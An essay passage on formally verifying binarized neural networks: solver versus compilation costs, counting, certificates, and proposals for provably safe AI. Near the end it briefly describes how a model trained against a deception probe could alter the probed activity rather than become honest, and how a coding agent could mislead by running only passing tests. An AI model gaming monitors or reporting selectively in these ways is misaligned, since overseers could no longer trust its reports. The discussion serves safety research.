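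The accuracy cost of these restrictions depends on the task. In the 2022 comparison by Benamira and colleagues, networks with the same window sizes and training schedule had the following accuracies:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 98.49% | 66.16% |
| Truth-table network, 27 inputs per filter | 98.47% | 58.08% |
| Truth-table network, 9 inputs per filter | 98.35% | 54.11% |
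| BNN | 96.98% | 53.53% |

Accuracy fell by almost nothing on digits but by 12 points on colour photographs at the smaller fan-in. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, the 2024 network with 16 inputs per filter reached 41.6% accuracy, while Benamira and colleagues note that newer BNNs reach about 70–75%. An earlier version with 48 inputs per filter reached 45.9%, but its tables were too large to turn into a formula for verification.

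Benamira and colleagues did not verify their most accurate networks. Their verified CIFAR-10 networks were at most 49% accurate. Another of their networks reached 84.63%, but it has about 1.2 billion gates and a real-valued first layer. Adding up the class scores also makes the circuits larger. In their small MNIST network, this step takes 360,000 gates on top of the about 34,000 before the final layer.

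This approach suits tabular data better. Benamira and colleagues reached 85.3% on Adult with 895 gates, and 77.6% on a breast cancer dataset with 71. Both results were slightly better than those of the original logic gate networks, which used more gates.

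## Deciding between compilation and a solver, and checking the answer

Kresse et al. and Benamira et al. gave each question to a SAT solver instead of compiling their networks. Approximate counters and bound-propagation verifiers also work without a compiled form, so it makes sense to compare how much computation each method is likely to need before compiling. With any of these methods, a bug in the program can produce a wrong answer, so the result needs a separate check.

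### Methods that answer one question at a time

A SAT solver assigns values to some variables, derives the values that follow, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Newer solvers for BNNs handle each neuron directly instead of translating it into clauses. CryptoMiniSat-BNN, built by Yang and colleagues, keeps each neuron as one constraint and tracks how many of its literals are true and how many are undecided. The example neuron fires when at least two of A, B and not C are true. If the solver has assumed that the neuron doesn't fire and that A is on, one literal is already true, so the other two must be false. The solver can therefore infer that B is off and C is on without using extra variables.

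*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) introduced this approach in a system called EEV. Jia and Rinard also trained BNNs with fewer connections and lower thresholds, to make them easier for the solver to verify. EEV verified BNNs hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact methods verified real-valued networks of the same architecture, and the BNNs' verified accuracy was usually comparable. As with truth-table networks, the comparison is between different networks, not between two ways of verifying the same one.

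An approximate counter estimates the number of bad inputs without finding them all. It adds random conditions, each fixing whether an odd or even number of certain bits must be on. Each condition removes about half of the remaining bad inputs. Once m conditions leave few enough for a solver to list, the counter multiplies the number left by 2^m. If 30 bad inputs remain after 15 conditions, the estimate is 30 × 2^15, or about 983,000. With the default settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

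Bound propagation works on ordinary networks with real weights. The verifier calculates the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. The earlier network computes the distance between x and y as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). If x is between 0.8 and 1 and y is between 0 and 0.1, the first term is between 0.7 and 1 and the second is 0. This proves the output is at least 0.7 throughout the region.

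The ranges can also be too wide. If x and y can both be anywhere from 0 to 1, each term is between 0 and 1, so the verifier can only conclude that the output is at most 2, although the true maximum is 1. Splitting the region along x = y lowers the bound to 1, because one term is always 0 when x ≥ y and the other is always 0 when x < y. Leading verifiers combine tighter bounds with many such splits.

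### When compilation saves time

Suppose compilation takes C seconds, each query on the compiled form takes q seconds, and a solver takes s seconds per question. For N questions, the total is C + Nq with compilation and Ns without it. Compilation is therefore faster when

N > C/(s − q),

provided that s is greater than q. If the solver is at least as fast as the compiled query, compilation never saves time.

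The table applies this rule to published times, in seconds.

| Task | C | q | s | C/(s − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shap scores for one housing block | 4,680 | 2.5 | 277 | 17 |
| Number of bad inputs within four flips of an image | 44.5 | 0.5 | 1,862 | 0.02 |
| Whether any input within four flips is bad | 44.5 | 0.5 | about 1 | about 90 |

The first row uses Bertossi and León's experiment, where s is the time to score a block by running the network as a black box. The other rows use a BNN with layer sizes 100, 50, 20 and 10 that Zhang and colleagues compiled with BDD4BNN. In the second row, compilation is faster even for a single count because the alternative is a slow approximate counter. In the third row, s is the average time CryptoMiniSat-BNN took on 960 robustness questions. Yang and colleagues used different networks and hardware, so the result of 90 is only a rough guide.

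N counts only questions about the compiled function. A circuit compiled for the region around one image can't be reused for the next image. Testing the robustness of 10,000 images involves one question about each of 10,000 regions, so compilation saves time only if compiling a region is faster than answering its question with a solver. BDD4BNN would take about 18 hours to compile all the regions for the 88% MNIST network at four flips, while a solver that averaged one second per question would take less than three hours. Compilation is more useful for asking many questions about the same region, such as which wrong classes occur, how often, and which pixels force them.

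The rule also holds only if compilation finishes. If it finishes with probability p and a failed attempt also takes C seconds, the break-even point becomes C/[p(s − q)]. At a distance of six flips, 48 of Zhang and colleagues' 80 cases finished, which gives p = 0.6 and raises the break-even point by two-thirds. The real increase is probably larger, since a failed run can take the full eight hours.

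### Exact counts compared with NPAQ

NPAQ, which Baluta and colleagues published in 2019, translates a BNN into CNF and applies an approximate counter. Zhang and colleagues compared it with BDD4BNN on four networks, ten images and distances of two to four flips, 120 cases in total. BDD4BNN finished all of them, and NPAQ timed out on five. On the other 115, BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster, with compilation time included. The table gives average times in seconds for three of the networks, leaving out the cases that NPAQ didn't finish.

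| Layer sizes | Flips | NPAQ | BDD4BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 10 | 2 | 271 | 0.65 |
| 100, 100, 10 | 4 | 3,862 | 662 |
| 100, 50, 20, 10 | 2 | 188 | 0.14 |
| 100, 50, 20, 10 | 4 | 1,862 | 45 |
| 784, 30, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 2 | 3,831 | 5.5 |
| 784, 30, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 4 | 7,979 | 6.4 |

On the 100-pixel networks, BDD4BNN's speed advantage over NPAQ shrinks quickly as the number of flips increases. For the first network, NPAQ's time rose by a factor of 14 between two flips and four, while BDD4BNN's rose by a factor of about 1,000. NPAQ's time rose by a factor of 4.2 from three flips to four. If it rose by the same factor again, NPAQ would take about 16,000 seconds at five flips, roughly as long as BDD4BNN's 17,399. On the 784-pixel network, BDD4BNN's advantage grew with the number of flips.

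BDD4BNN's exact counts also made it possible to check NPAQ's guarantee that its estimate will be within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count at least 80% of the time. The estimate was within that factor in 89 of the 115 cases (77%), too high in 19 and too low in seven. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is below the promised 80%, but the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance. If the cases were independent and NPAQ had exactly an 80% chance of success in each, it would succeed in 89 or fewer in more than a quarter of such experiments.

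A published exact count can be wrong too. For the fourth network, with layer sizes 100, 100, 50 and 10, Zhang and colleagues report that an average of 97% of the inputs within four flips were bad, compared with 26% within three. NPAQ's estimate for four flips was 32%. The 97% can't be right, because their search for safe distances found that at most 3% of these inputs were bad for four of the ten images. The average for the nine images that NPAQ finished is therefore at most 68%. The 97% may be a misprint, and running the network on all 4,087,976 inputs around each image would give the correct figure.

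### Faster solvers for binarized networks

Yang and colleagues used the same kind of native constraints for solving, counting and checking the results. They tested their tools on 960 robustness problems from NPAQ's benchmark, 125 of which have no bad input. CryptoMiniSat-BNN solved all 125, and a separate program confirmed 124 of the proofs within the 500-second time limit. CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, gave only 77 confirmed results with a CNF encoding.

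The difference was much larger for counting. Their approximate counter produced certified results for 827 of the 960 problems, compared with 41 for the CNF-based counter. The CNF-based counter finished 663 counts, but most of its certificates were too large to check in time because they had to record the value of every auxiliary variable in every solution listed. Without certificates, the gap was much smaller, with their counter finishing 868 problems and the CNF-based one 770.

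For single yes-or-no questions about BNNs, the solver is now the better default. It solved all 960 questions within 75 seconds each, while many compilations took far longer.

The better method for counting is less clear, because Yang and colleagues didn't test BDD4BNN or its successor. They tested Ganak, an exact counter that works on CNF, and it finished only 424 problems. Ganak's result is weak evidence against compilation, since BDD4BNN avoids CNF and was much faster than a CNF encoding in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Compilation is probably still faster for small regions and for networks with many inputs and narrow layers. Approximate counting is likely better when the region is large enough, or the layers wide enough, to exhaust the compiler's memory.

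An error of a factor of 1.8 makes no difference if the safety requirement is fewer than one bad input in 1,000 and the estimate is one in a million. The 80% confidence level is more of a concern, because it allows about 165 of the 827 certified counts to be outside their stated range. The certificate shows that the counter followed its algorithm, but not that the random conditions it used gave a good estimate.

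### Verifiers for ordinary networks

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify networks with real weights. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, and in each one the tools had to determine whether a network has any input that violates a given property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving the property or finding a violation.

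| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Binarized traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 |

The 87% MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues compiled has about 47,000 weights, so VGG-16 is nearly 3,000 times larger. However, the VGG-16 problems are about small changes to single images, and some allow only one pixel to change. Tool developers propose many of the problems and vote on which to include, so the 94% doesn't estimate how often verification succeeds in general. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems that the organisers chose partly for their difficulty.

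The traffic-sign results are the most relevant to BNNs. In all 36 solved problems, the tools found a violation, and no tool proved any of these networks robust around an image. Larger BNNs are therefore not necessarily easy for general verifiers, though perhaps few of the properties were true.

Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, partly because of a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. A false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so others may have gone unnoticed. One set of 60 problems reduces this risk by including networks with hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT was wrong on eight of them. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to have proofs that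 a separate program can check.

Checkable proofs also reduce the need to trust how someone wrote a verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems and the organisers recorded no wrong answers, but a program can pass every test and still contain a bug.

### Floating-point errors

Many verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed program rounds after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases over the real numbers as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003, so a proof that it never decreases is correct for real numbers but does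 not hold for the program.

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the specification's limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample. The 2026 competition required inputs to meet the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output missed the required value by up to 0.0001 still earned points, but the organisers didn't use it to reject another tool's proof.

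Verifying the program's code would avoid this gap, but current tools can rarely do it. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of them and wrong on 3%.

Rounding is less of a problem for BNNs because their neurons add up values of +1 and −1, and 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly. Rounding can still affect the batch normalisation step or the conversion of a greyscale image to black and white.

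### Checking a compiled form

A bug in a compiler can be more damaging than one in a solver, because it can affect every later query. A reported bad input is easy to confirm by running the network on it. A claim that no bad input exists, or that there are exactly 34,984, needs evidence that the compiled form is equivalent to the source formula.

This requires two checks. The first is that every input the circuit accepts satisfies the formula. For each clause, the checker sets all the clause's literals to false and tests whether the circuit can still be true, which is quick for a DNNF. The second is that the circuit accepts every input that satisfies the formula. *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* (2019) proves that this check is coNP-complete even for decision-DNNFs. For instance, if the circuit is the constant 0, the checker has to prove that the formula has no solution,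 which is as hard as the original problem.

The remedy is for the compiler to record a reason each time the circuit rejects an input. Each "do not fire" end point gets a clause of the formula that is false on every path leading there. For the example neuron, with the formula (A or B) and (A or not C) and (B or not C), the record is

| Path | Result | False clause |
|---|---|---|
| C off, A on | fire | |
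| C off, A off, B on | fire | |
| C off, A off, B off | do not fire | A or B |
| C on, A off | do not fire | A or not C |
| C on, A on, B off | do not fire | B or not C |
| C on, A on, B on | fire | |

The checker only has to confirm that these clauses are false, so it doesn't need to search. Even in a large diagram, it can do this in polynomial time without listing all the paths. The extra information can make the diagram larger. For example, the smallest OBDD for this neuron shares one B node between the cases "C off, A off" and "C on, A on". The two cases violate different clauses when B is off, so the certified version needs two B nodes.

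Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) describe a more general method for d-DNNFs in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, having first presented the method in 2023. A separate program takes the compiler's circuit and writes a proof that the circuit is deterministic and equivalent to the source CNF. They used the proof assistant Lean to verify the program that checks the proof and counts the solutions, so the user doesn't have to trust the compiler.

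Other projects combine proof and testing. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) describes a system that certifies each compiled circuit against its formula before using it, but relies on how it builds circuits to guarantee the structure needed for counting. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) reports tests that list the solutions of both the circuit and the formula, check each list against the other form, and compare counts from three methods. All the counts agreed. This is good evidence for the tested cases, but listing every solution is impossible for most large circuits.

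These certificates start from a CNF formula, so they don't directly apply to BDD4BNN, which builds its diagrams from cardinality constraints. One can still run simple tests, such as checking that the counts for all the classes add up to the number of inputs in the region, and running the network on random inputs drawn from each class's diagram.

Proofs are worth the extra effort because they can expose bugs in the solver. Yang and colleagues found one when they ran their benchmarks through the certification process, and they write that ordinary testing would not easily have found it. When a neuron doesn't fire, their solver negates its literals so that it can still use an "at least k" condition. The example neuron doesn't fire when at least two of "not A", "not B" and "C" are true. The solver negated the literals but didn't update which values it was watching for, so it could count a false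 literal as true and draw wrong conclusions.

### What certificates leave out

A certificate usually confirms a statement about a formula. It leaves several possible errors unchecked:

- The formula may not match the network, for example because the translation handles ties or batch normalisation differently.
- The deployed program may round numbers that the formula treats as exact.
- The preparation of the input may differ. A proof about black-and-white pixels says nothing about how the system converts a camera image.
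- The property may not express what its author meant, or the region may leave out the inputs that matter.
- The developer may later retrain, compress or replace the network.

For BNNs, a developer can check the translation and the arithmetic of each neuron together. A neuron with n binary inputs has only n + 1 possible sums, so the developer can run the deployed code on one input for each sum and see where the output changes. For a neuron that reads 784 pixels, this takes 785 tests. If the output changes at the k used in the formula, the constraint matches the code for every input, provided that the literals are right and the code always gives the same output for the same sum. A neuron with real weights can have a different sum for almost every input, so this test would be impractical.

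## Whether compilation can support safety claims about large models

The networks in the compilation experiments had at most tens of thousands of weights, while the largest language models have trillions. A safety claim about a large model would therefore have to rely on compiling something smaller, such as code extracted from the model, one of its components, or a simple program that checks its output.

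### Proposals for provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the best tool for controlling AI that is more capable than people. Even a superintelligent system can't do something that is provably impossible, and checking a proof takes little computation. They don't propose to verify neural networks directly, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy". They would use networks to discover algorithms and then run ordinary code:

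1. Developers train a network on a task.
2. People write a formal specification of what the finished program must and must not do, with help from AI.
3. A second AI works out the algorithm from the network's weights and rewrites it as code.
4. AI finds a proof that the code meets the specification.
5. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any code without one.

Step 3 resembles compilation, and compiling a digit network into an SDD is an exact but tiny example of it. But the code in step 3 doesn't have to match the network on every input, because the developer deploys the code and the proof only has to cover what is deployed. The same is true when a decision tree replaces a control network. The code does have to perform well enough to be worth deploying. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks are better at learning but have no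 advantage once training is over.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a quantitative safety guarantee requires three components. A world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

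Compilation could serve as the verifier in a safety claim, but the specification and the world model would have to come from elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, where level 9 requires a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure. An exact count on a compiled network meets this standard for a stated distribution of inputs.

Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000. One way to limit this is to verify a system for a short period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

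### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their guarantee covered bugs in the code but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. In an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

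World models are especially hard to build when people are involved. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they operate. Dickson replies that predicting exactly how a new virus affects the body would take a complete physical simulation of both. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 simulated minutes. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues more generally that even with a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality.

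*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is correct. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can still support a proof that nothing overheats. An upper circuit works on the same principle, since it may raise false alarms but never misses a bad input. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with incoming data and switch to a backup system if the two don't match.

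This answer works well for temperatures and distances, but less well for people. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce such a cautious model of human psychology. A model that allows for every possible reaction to a sentence would be correct, but a verifier using it could prove almost no sentence harmless.

Specifications raise a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to formalise a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. They point to easier cases, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens. The synthesizer could check each order against a list without simulating the human body, which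 answers much of Dickson's objection, but it would not stop a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. This is a fair objection to verifying a whole language model. Verifiers have handled an image network with 138 million parameters, but only for small changes to single images. Replacing the network with code would avoid the problem, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If that doubt is justified, some tasks would still depend on unverified networks.

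Timing is another weakness of the extraction plan. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late. They hope that a separate AI can extract the knowledge sooner by studying the trained network from outside. Whether this works depends on how well researchers, or their tools, can explain what a network computes.

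### Circuits in interpretability research

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it runs. They also look for "circuits", but they use the word to mean a subgraph of the model, a set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. In a transformer, the components might be neurons or attention heads. Attention heads determine how much each token draws on the others and pass information between tokens.

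| | Logical circuit | Interpretability circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Components | logic gates | neurons, attention heads and their connections |
| Values passed between them | 0 or 1 | usually real numbers |
| Agreement with the network | exact on every input, or on a stated region | usually measured on a sample |
| Rest of the network | already included in the function | removed or replaced with fixed values |
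| Main use | finding and counting bad inputs | explaining where a behaviour comes from |

Researchers often test an interpretability circuit by replacing everything outside it with zeros or average values (ablation) and checking whether the behaviour remains. If it does, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the tested inputs, but another input might activate a part of the model that the circuit leaves out.

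The search can also produce spurious explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several common methods, including some that intervene on the network, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. A circuit that passes such tests is better supported, but it is still a hypothesis about how the network behaves on untested inputs.

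### What a proof about one component needs

An interpretability circuit can support a proof by compilation only if it has discrete inputs, an exact function, and a limit on the effect of everything it leaves out.

Text consists of discrete tokens, but components inside a model receive real numbers. Suppose a neuron receives 4,096 of them, each number and each weight is rounded to four bits, and the output is reduced to whether the weighted sum reaches a threshold. The neuron is then a threshold function of 16,384 bits, and the partial-sum construction gives an OBDD with at most about 7 billion nodes. Shi and colleagues ran out of memory at roughly that size, so compiling one heavily rounded neuron might just be possible.

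The diagram would be of little use by itself. It would describe the rounded neuron rather than the original, and it would cover 2^16,384 input patterns, almost none of which could be produced by any text. A compiler would have to pass every relevant text through all the earlier layers to find the patterns that can occur, and BDD4BNN can do this only for small networks.

A narrow task can limit the possible inputs. If a prompt has one blank with 200 possible entries, a developer can test them all. With ten such blanks there are about 10^23 prompts, too many to test, but a compiled form might help if the model's answer depends on the blanks in a simple way. A proof based on the compiled form would cover only prompts with exactly the same wording around the blanks.

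The rest of the model is usually the hardest part. Suppose a circuit scores a safe token 3 points above a forbidden one. If the rest of the model can never change this difference by more than 2 points, the safe token always scores higher. If it can change the difference by 4 points, the safe token may not always score higher, even if the average change on test prompts is only 0.1.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to provide guarantees about circuits in vision models. Its algorithms can certify that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, or while the values that replace the rest of the model vary over a range. They can also guarantee that a circuit is minimal in various senses. In the experiments, these circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than those from standard methods. They still work with real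 numbers, so certifying agreement doesn't make counting or the other compiled queries fast.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models answer 99.92% of the 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs correctly.

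Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4. For the input 5, 9, 3, 10, the 10 receives about 77% of the attention and the 9 about 22%, so the model outputs 10.

They used this explanation to write 102 proof strategies, each computing a guaranteed lower bound on a model's accuracy. The table gives averages for four of these strategies over the 151 models. Unexplained dimensions are the numbers that a proof must take from the model because the explanation doesn't predict them.

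| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 2^30 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 2^14 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 2^13 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, minimising the parts separately | 2^21 | 2^13 | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It uses no explanation, so all 64 output scores for each of the 2^24 inputs count as unexplained, which gives 2^30 dimensions.

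The cubic proof relies on how attention mixes its inputs. To show that the model is right on 5, 9, 3, 10, it is enough to check simpler sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. These include 9, 9, 9, 10 and 5, 10, 5, 10. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

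The sub-cubic proofs save more computation by treating all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assuming the worst case for that group. The model gives these numbers little attention, so the assumption often doesn't weaken the result. When it does, the proof has to count a correct answer as a possible error.

The bound a proof gives also depends on how it combines worst cases. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number, and the parts are 10 and 0 in one case and 0 and 10 in the other. The sum is always 10, but minimising each part separately gives 0 because it ignores the shared variable. The d-DNNF counting method also ignores shared variables when it runs on an ordinary circuit. Gross and colleagues avoid much of the loss by moving the shared variation into one part before minimising, which raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

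More accurate explanations also gave tighter results without longer proofs. The main attention pattern is a table with a row and a column for each of the 64 numbers, and the explanation reduces it to one rule, "attend more to larger numbers". Proofs that rely on this rule gave higher proven accuracies for models whose tables were closer to it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them.

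The unexplained remainder limits how far the method can go. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried to simplify each one separately, which left a small error each time. When they assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They could avoid this only by multiplying out the matrices, which gives up some of the saving in computation.

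Deeper networks could make this much worse. If the worst case doubles an error at every layer, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after 10 layers and 1,000 after 20. Gross and colleagues suspect that real errors often stay small for no reason that can be explained briefly. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with typical ones, but the result would be an estimate rather than a proof.

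A proven accuracy of at least 95.3% is also a weak basis for a safety claim. It allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, although the models give only about 13,000 on average. Even one wrong answer would break a rule that something must never happen. A developer could still use the proof by running the model only on inputs that the proof certifies and rejecting the rest.

Exact compilation is also possible for a model this small. The four numbers take 24 bits, so an OBDD that identifies the roughly 13,000 wrong answers needs at most about 320,000 nodes, or 24 for each wrong answer. But finding those answers requires the brute-force run. With 20 numbers there would be 2^120 inputs, too many to enumerate, so a proof would have to use the model's structure.

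### How much of a large model can researchers explain?

A compact proof about a large model would need an explanation that leaves little out, and the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from seeking complete explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but that a complete account has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

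Researchers at the company Goodfire are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable, but 99–100% were after researchers changed the architecture and kept the model size and training data the same. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that short descriptions predict when language models' neurons fire.

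If this holds up, extracting code from large models looks more feasible. But a description that is usually right is not an exact function. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues examine responds to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes. The description "fires on Colorado" would pass most tests, but a proof would also have to cover the neuron's response to tornadoes.

The small parts that an analysis leaves out also add up across a model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that a small share of activations accounts for most of the model's predictive accuracy. However, the 2.9% is an average, and the removed activations could still determine the output on rare prompts, where a safety proof matters most.

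### Testing two claims

"This filter never passes a listed string" is a provable claim. Suppose the listed string is "ab", and the filter cuts the text into blocks of two characters and rejects any block that reads "ab". It cuts the text "xaby" into "xa" and "by", so it passes the text. A verifier can find this mistake by tracking the filter alongside a small automaton that recognises "ab" anywhere in the text.

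A corrected filter remembers whether the last character was "a" and rejects the text if "b" comes next. When the verifier tracks this filter and the automaton together, only three combinations can occur:

| Text so far | Filter | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| no "ab", last character is not "a" | waiting | waiting |
| no "ab", last character is "a" | has seen "a" | has seen "a" |
| contains "ab" | has rejected the text | has found the string |

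The automaton never finds the string while the filter is still passing the text, so the claim is true for texts of any length. The automaton needs about one state for each character in the list, so a list of 10,000 strings of 20 characters needs at most 200,001 states.

If every output of a language model goes through this filter, the guarantee holds whatever the model does, and nobody has to compile or understand the model. The guarantee covers only the exact strings, so the filter would let through a spaced-out, translated or encoded version of one.

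A neural network could learn to catch such variations, but the claim would then have the same problem as the rule about braking for pedestrians, because an exact definition of a variation could replace the network. This limits the use of compilation for text, because tasks that need a network's judgement usually have no exact rule, and code is often enough for those that do have one.

Compilation is more promising for a small learned component with yes/no inputs and a rule that people can write down. Suppose an AI agent asks permission before each action, and a trained binary network decides whether to allow it based on 40 yes/no facts, such as whether the action uses the internet and whether the user has approved it. If the network compiles, a verifier can prove that it never allows internet use without approval across all 2^40 (about a trillion) combinations, or list the exceptions. For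 the guarantee to cover the whole agent, other code must also determine the 40 facts correctly, and no action can bypass the check.

The claim "the model does not deceive" has no such formula. Tegmark and Omohundro include "never lies" among the requirements that developers should impose by proof, but a lie is more than a false statement. If a model states that a door is locked because it has wrong information, the statement is false but not a lie. A model can also mislead with a true statement, for example by telling its user that it has deleted nothing today when it deleted files yesterday.

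A specification that forbids deception would have to define what the output means, what the model takes to be true, and what the user is likely to conclude. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that refers to the model's own "beliefs", in their case about harm, and note that it requires a reliable way to extract those beliefs, which is difficult for a black-box model. A developer could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and define deception as asserting something that the probe marks as false. This rule is formal, so a verifier could in principle check it, but a proof would show only that the model never contradicts the probe. If the developer also trained the model to satisfy the rule, the model might learn to change the activity that the probe reads instead of becoming honest.

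Some narrower claims about honesty are easy to check. For example, one could require that a coding agent never report a successful test run when the test log records a failure. If the report has a fixed field for the result, a few lines of code can compare that field with the log and block any report that doesn't match. The agent could still mislead the user by running only the tests it expects to pass.
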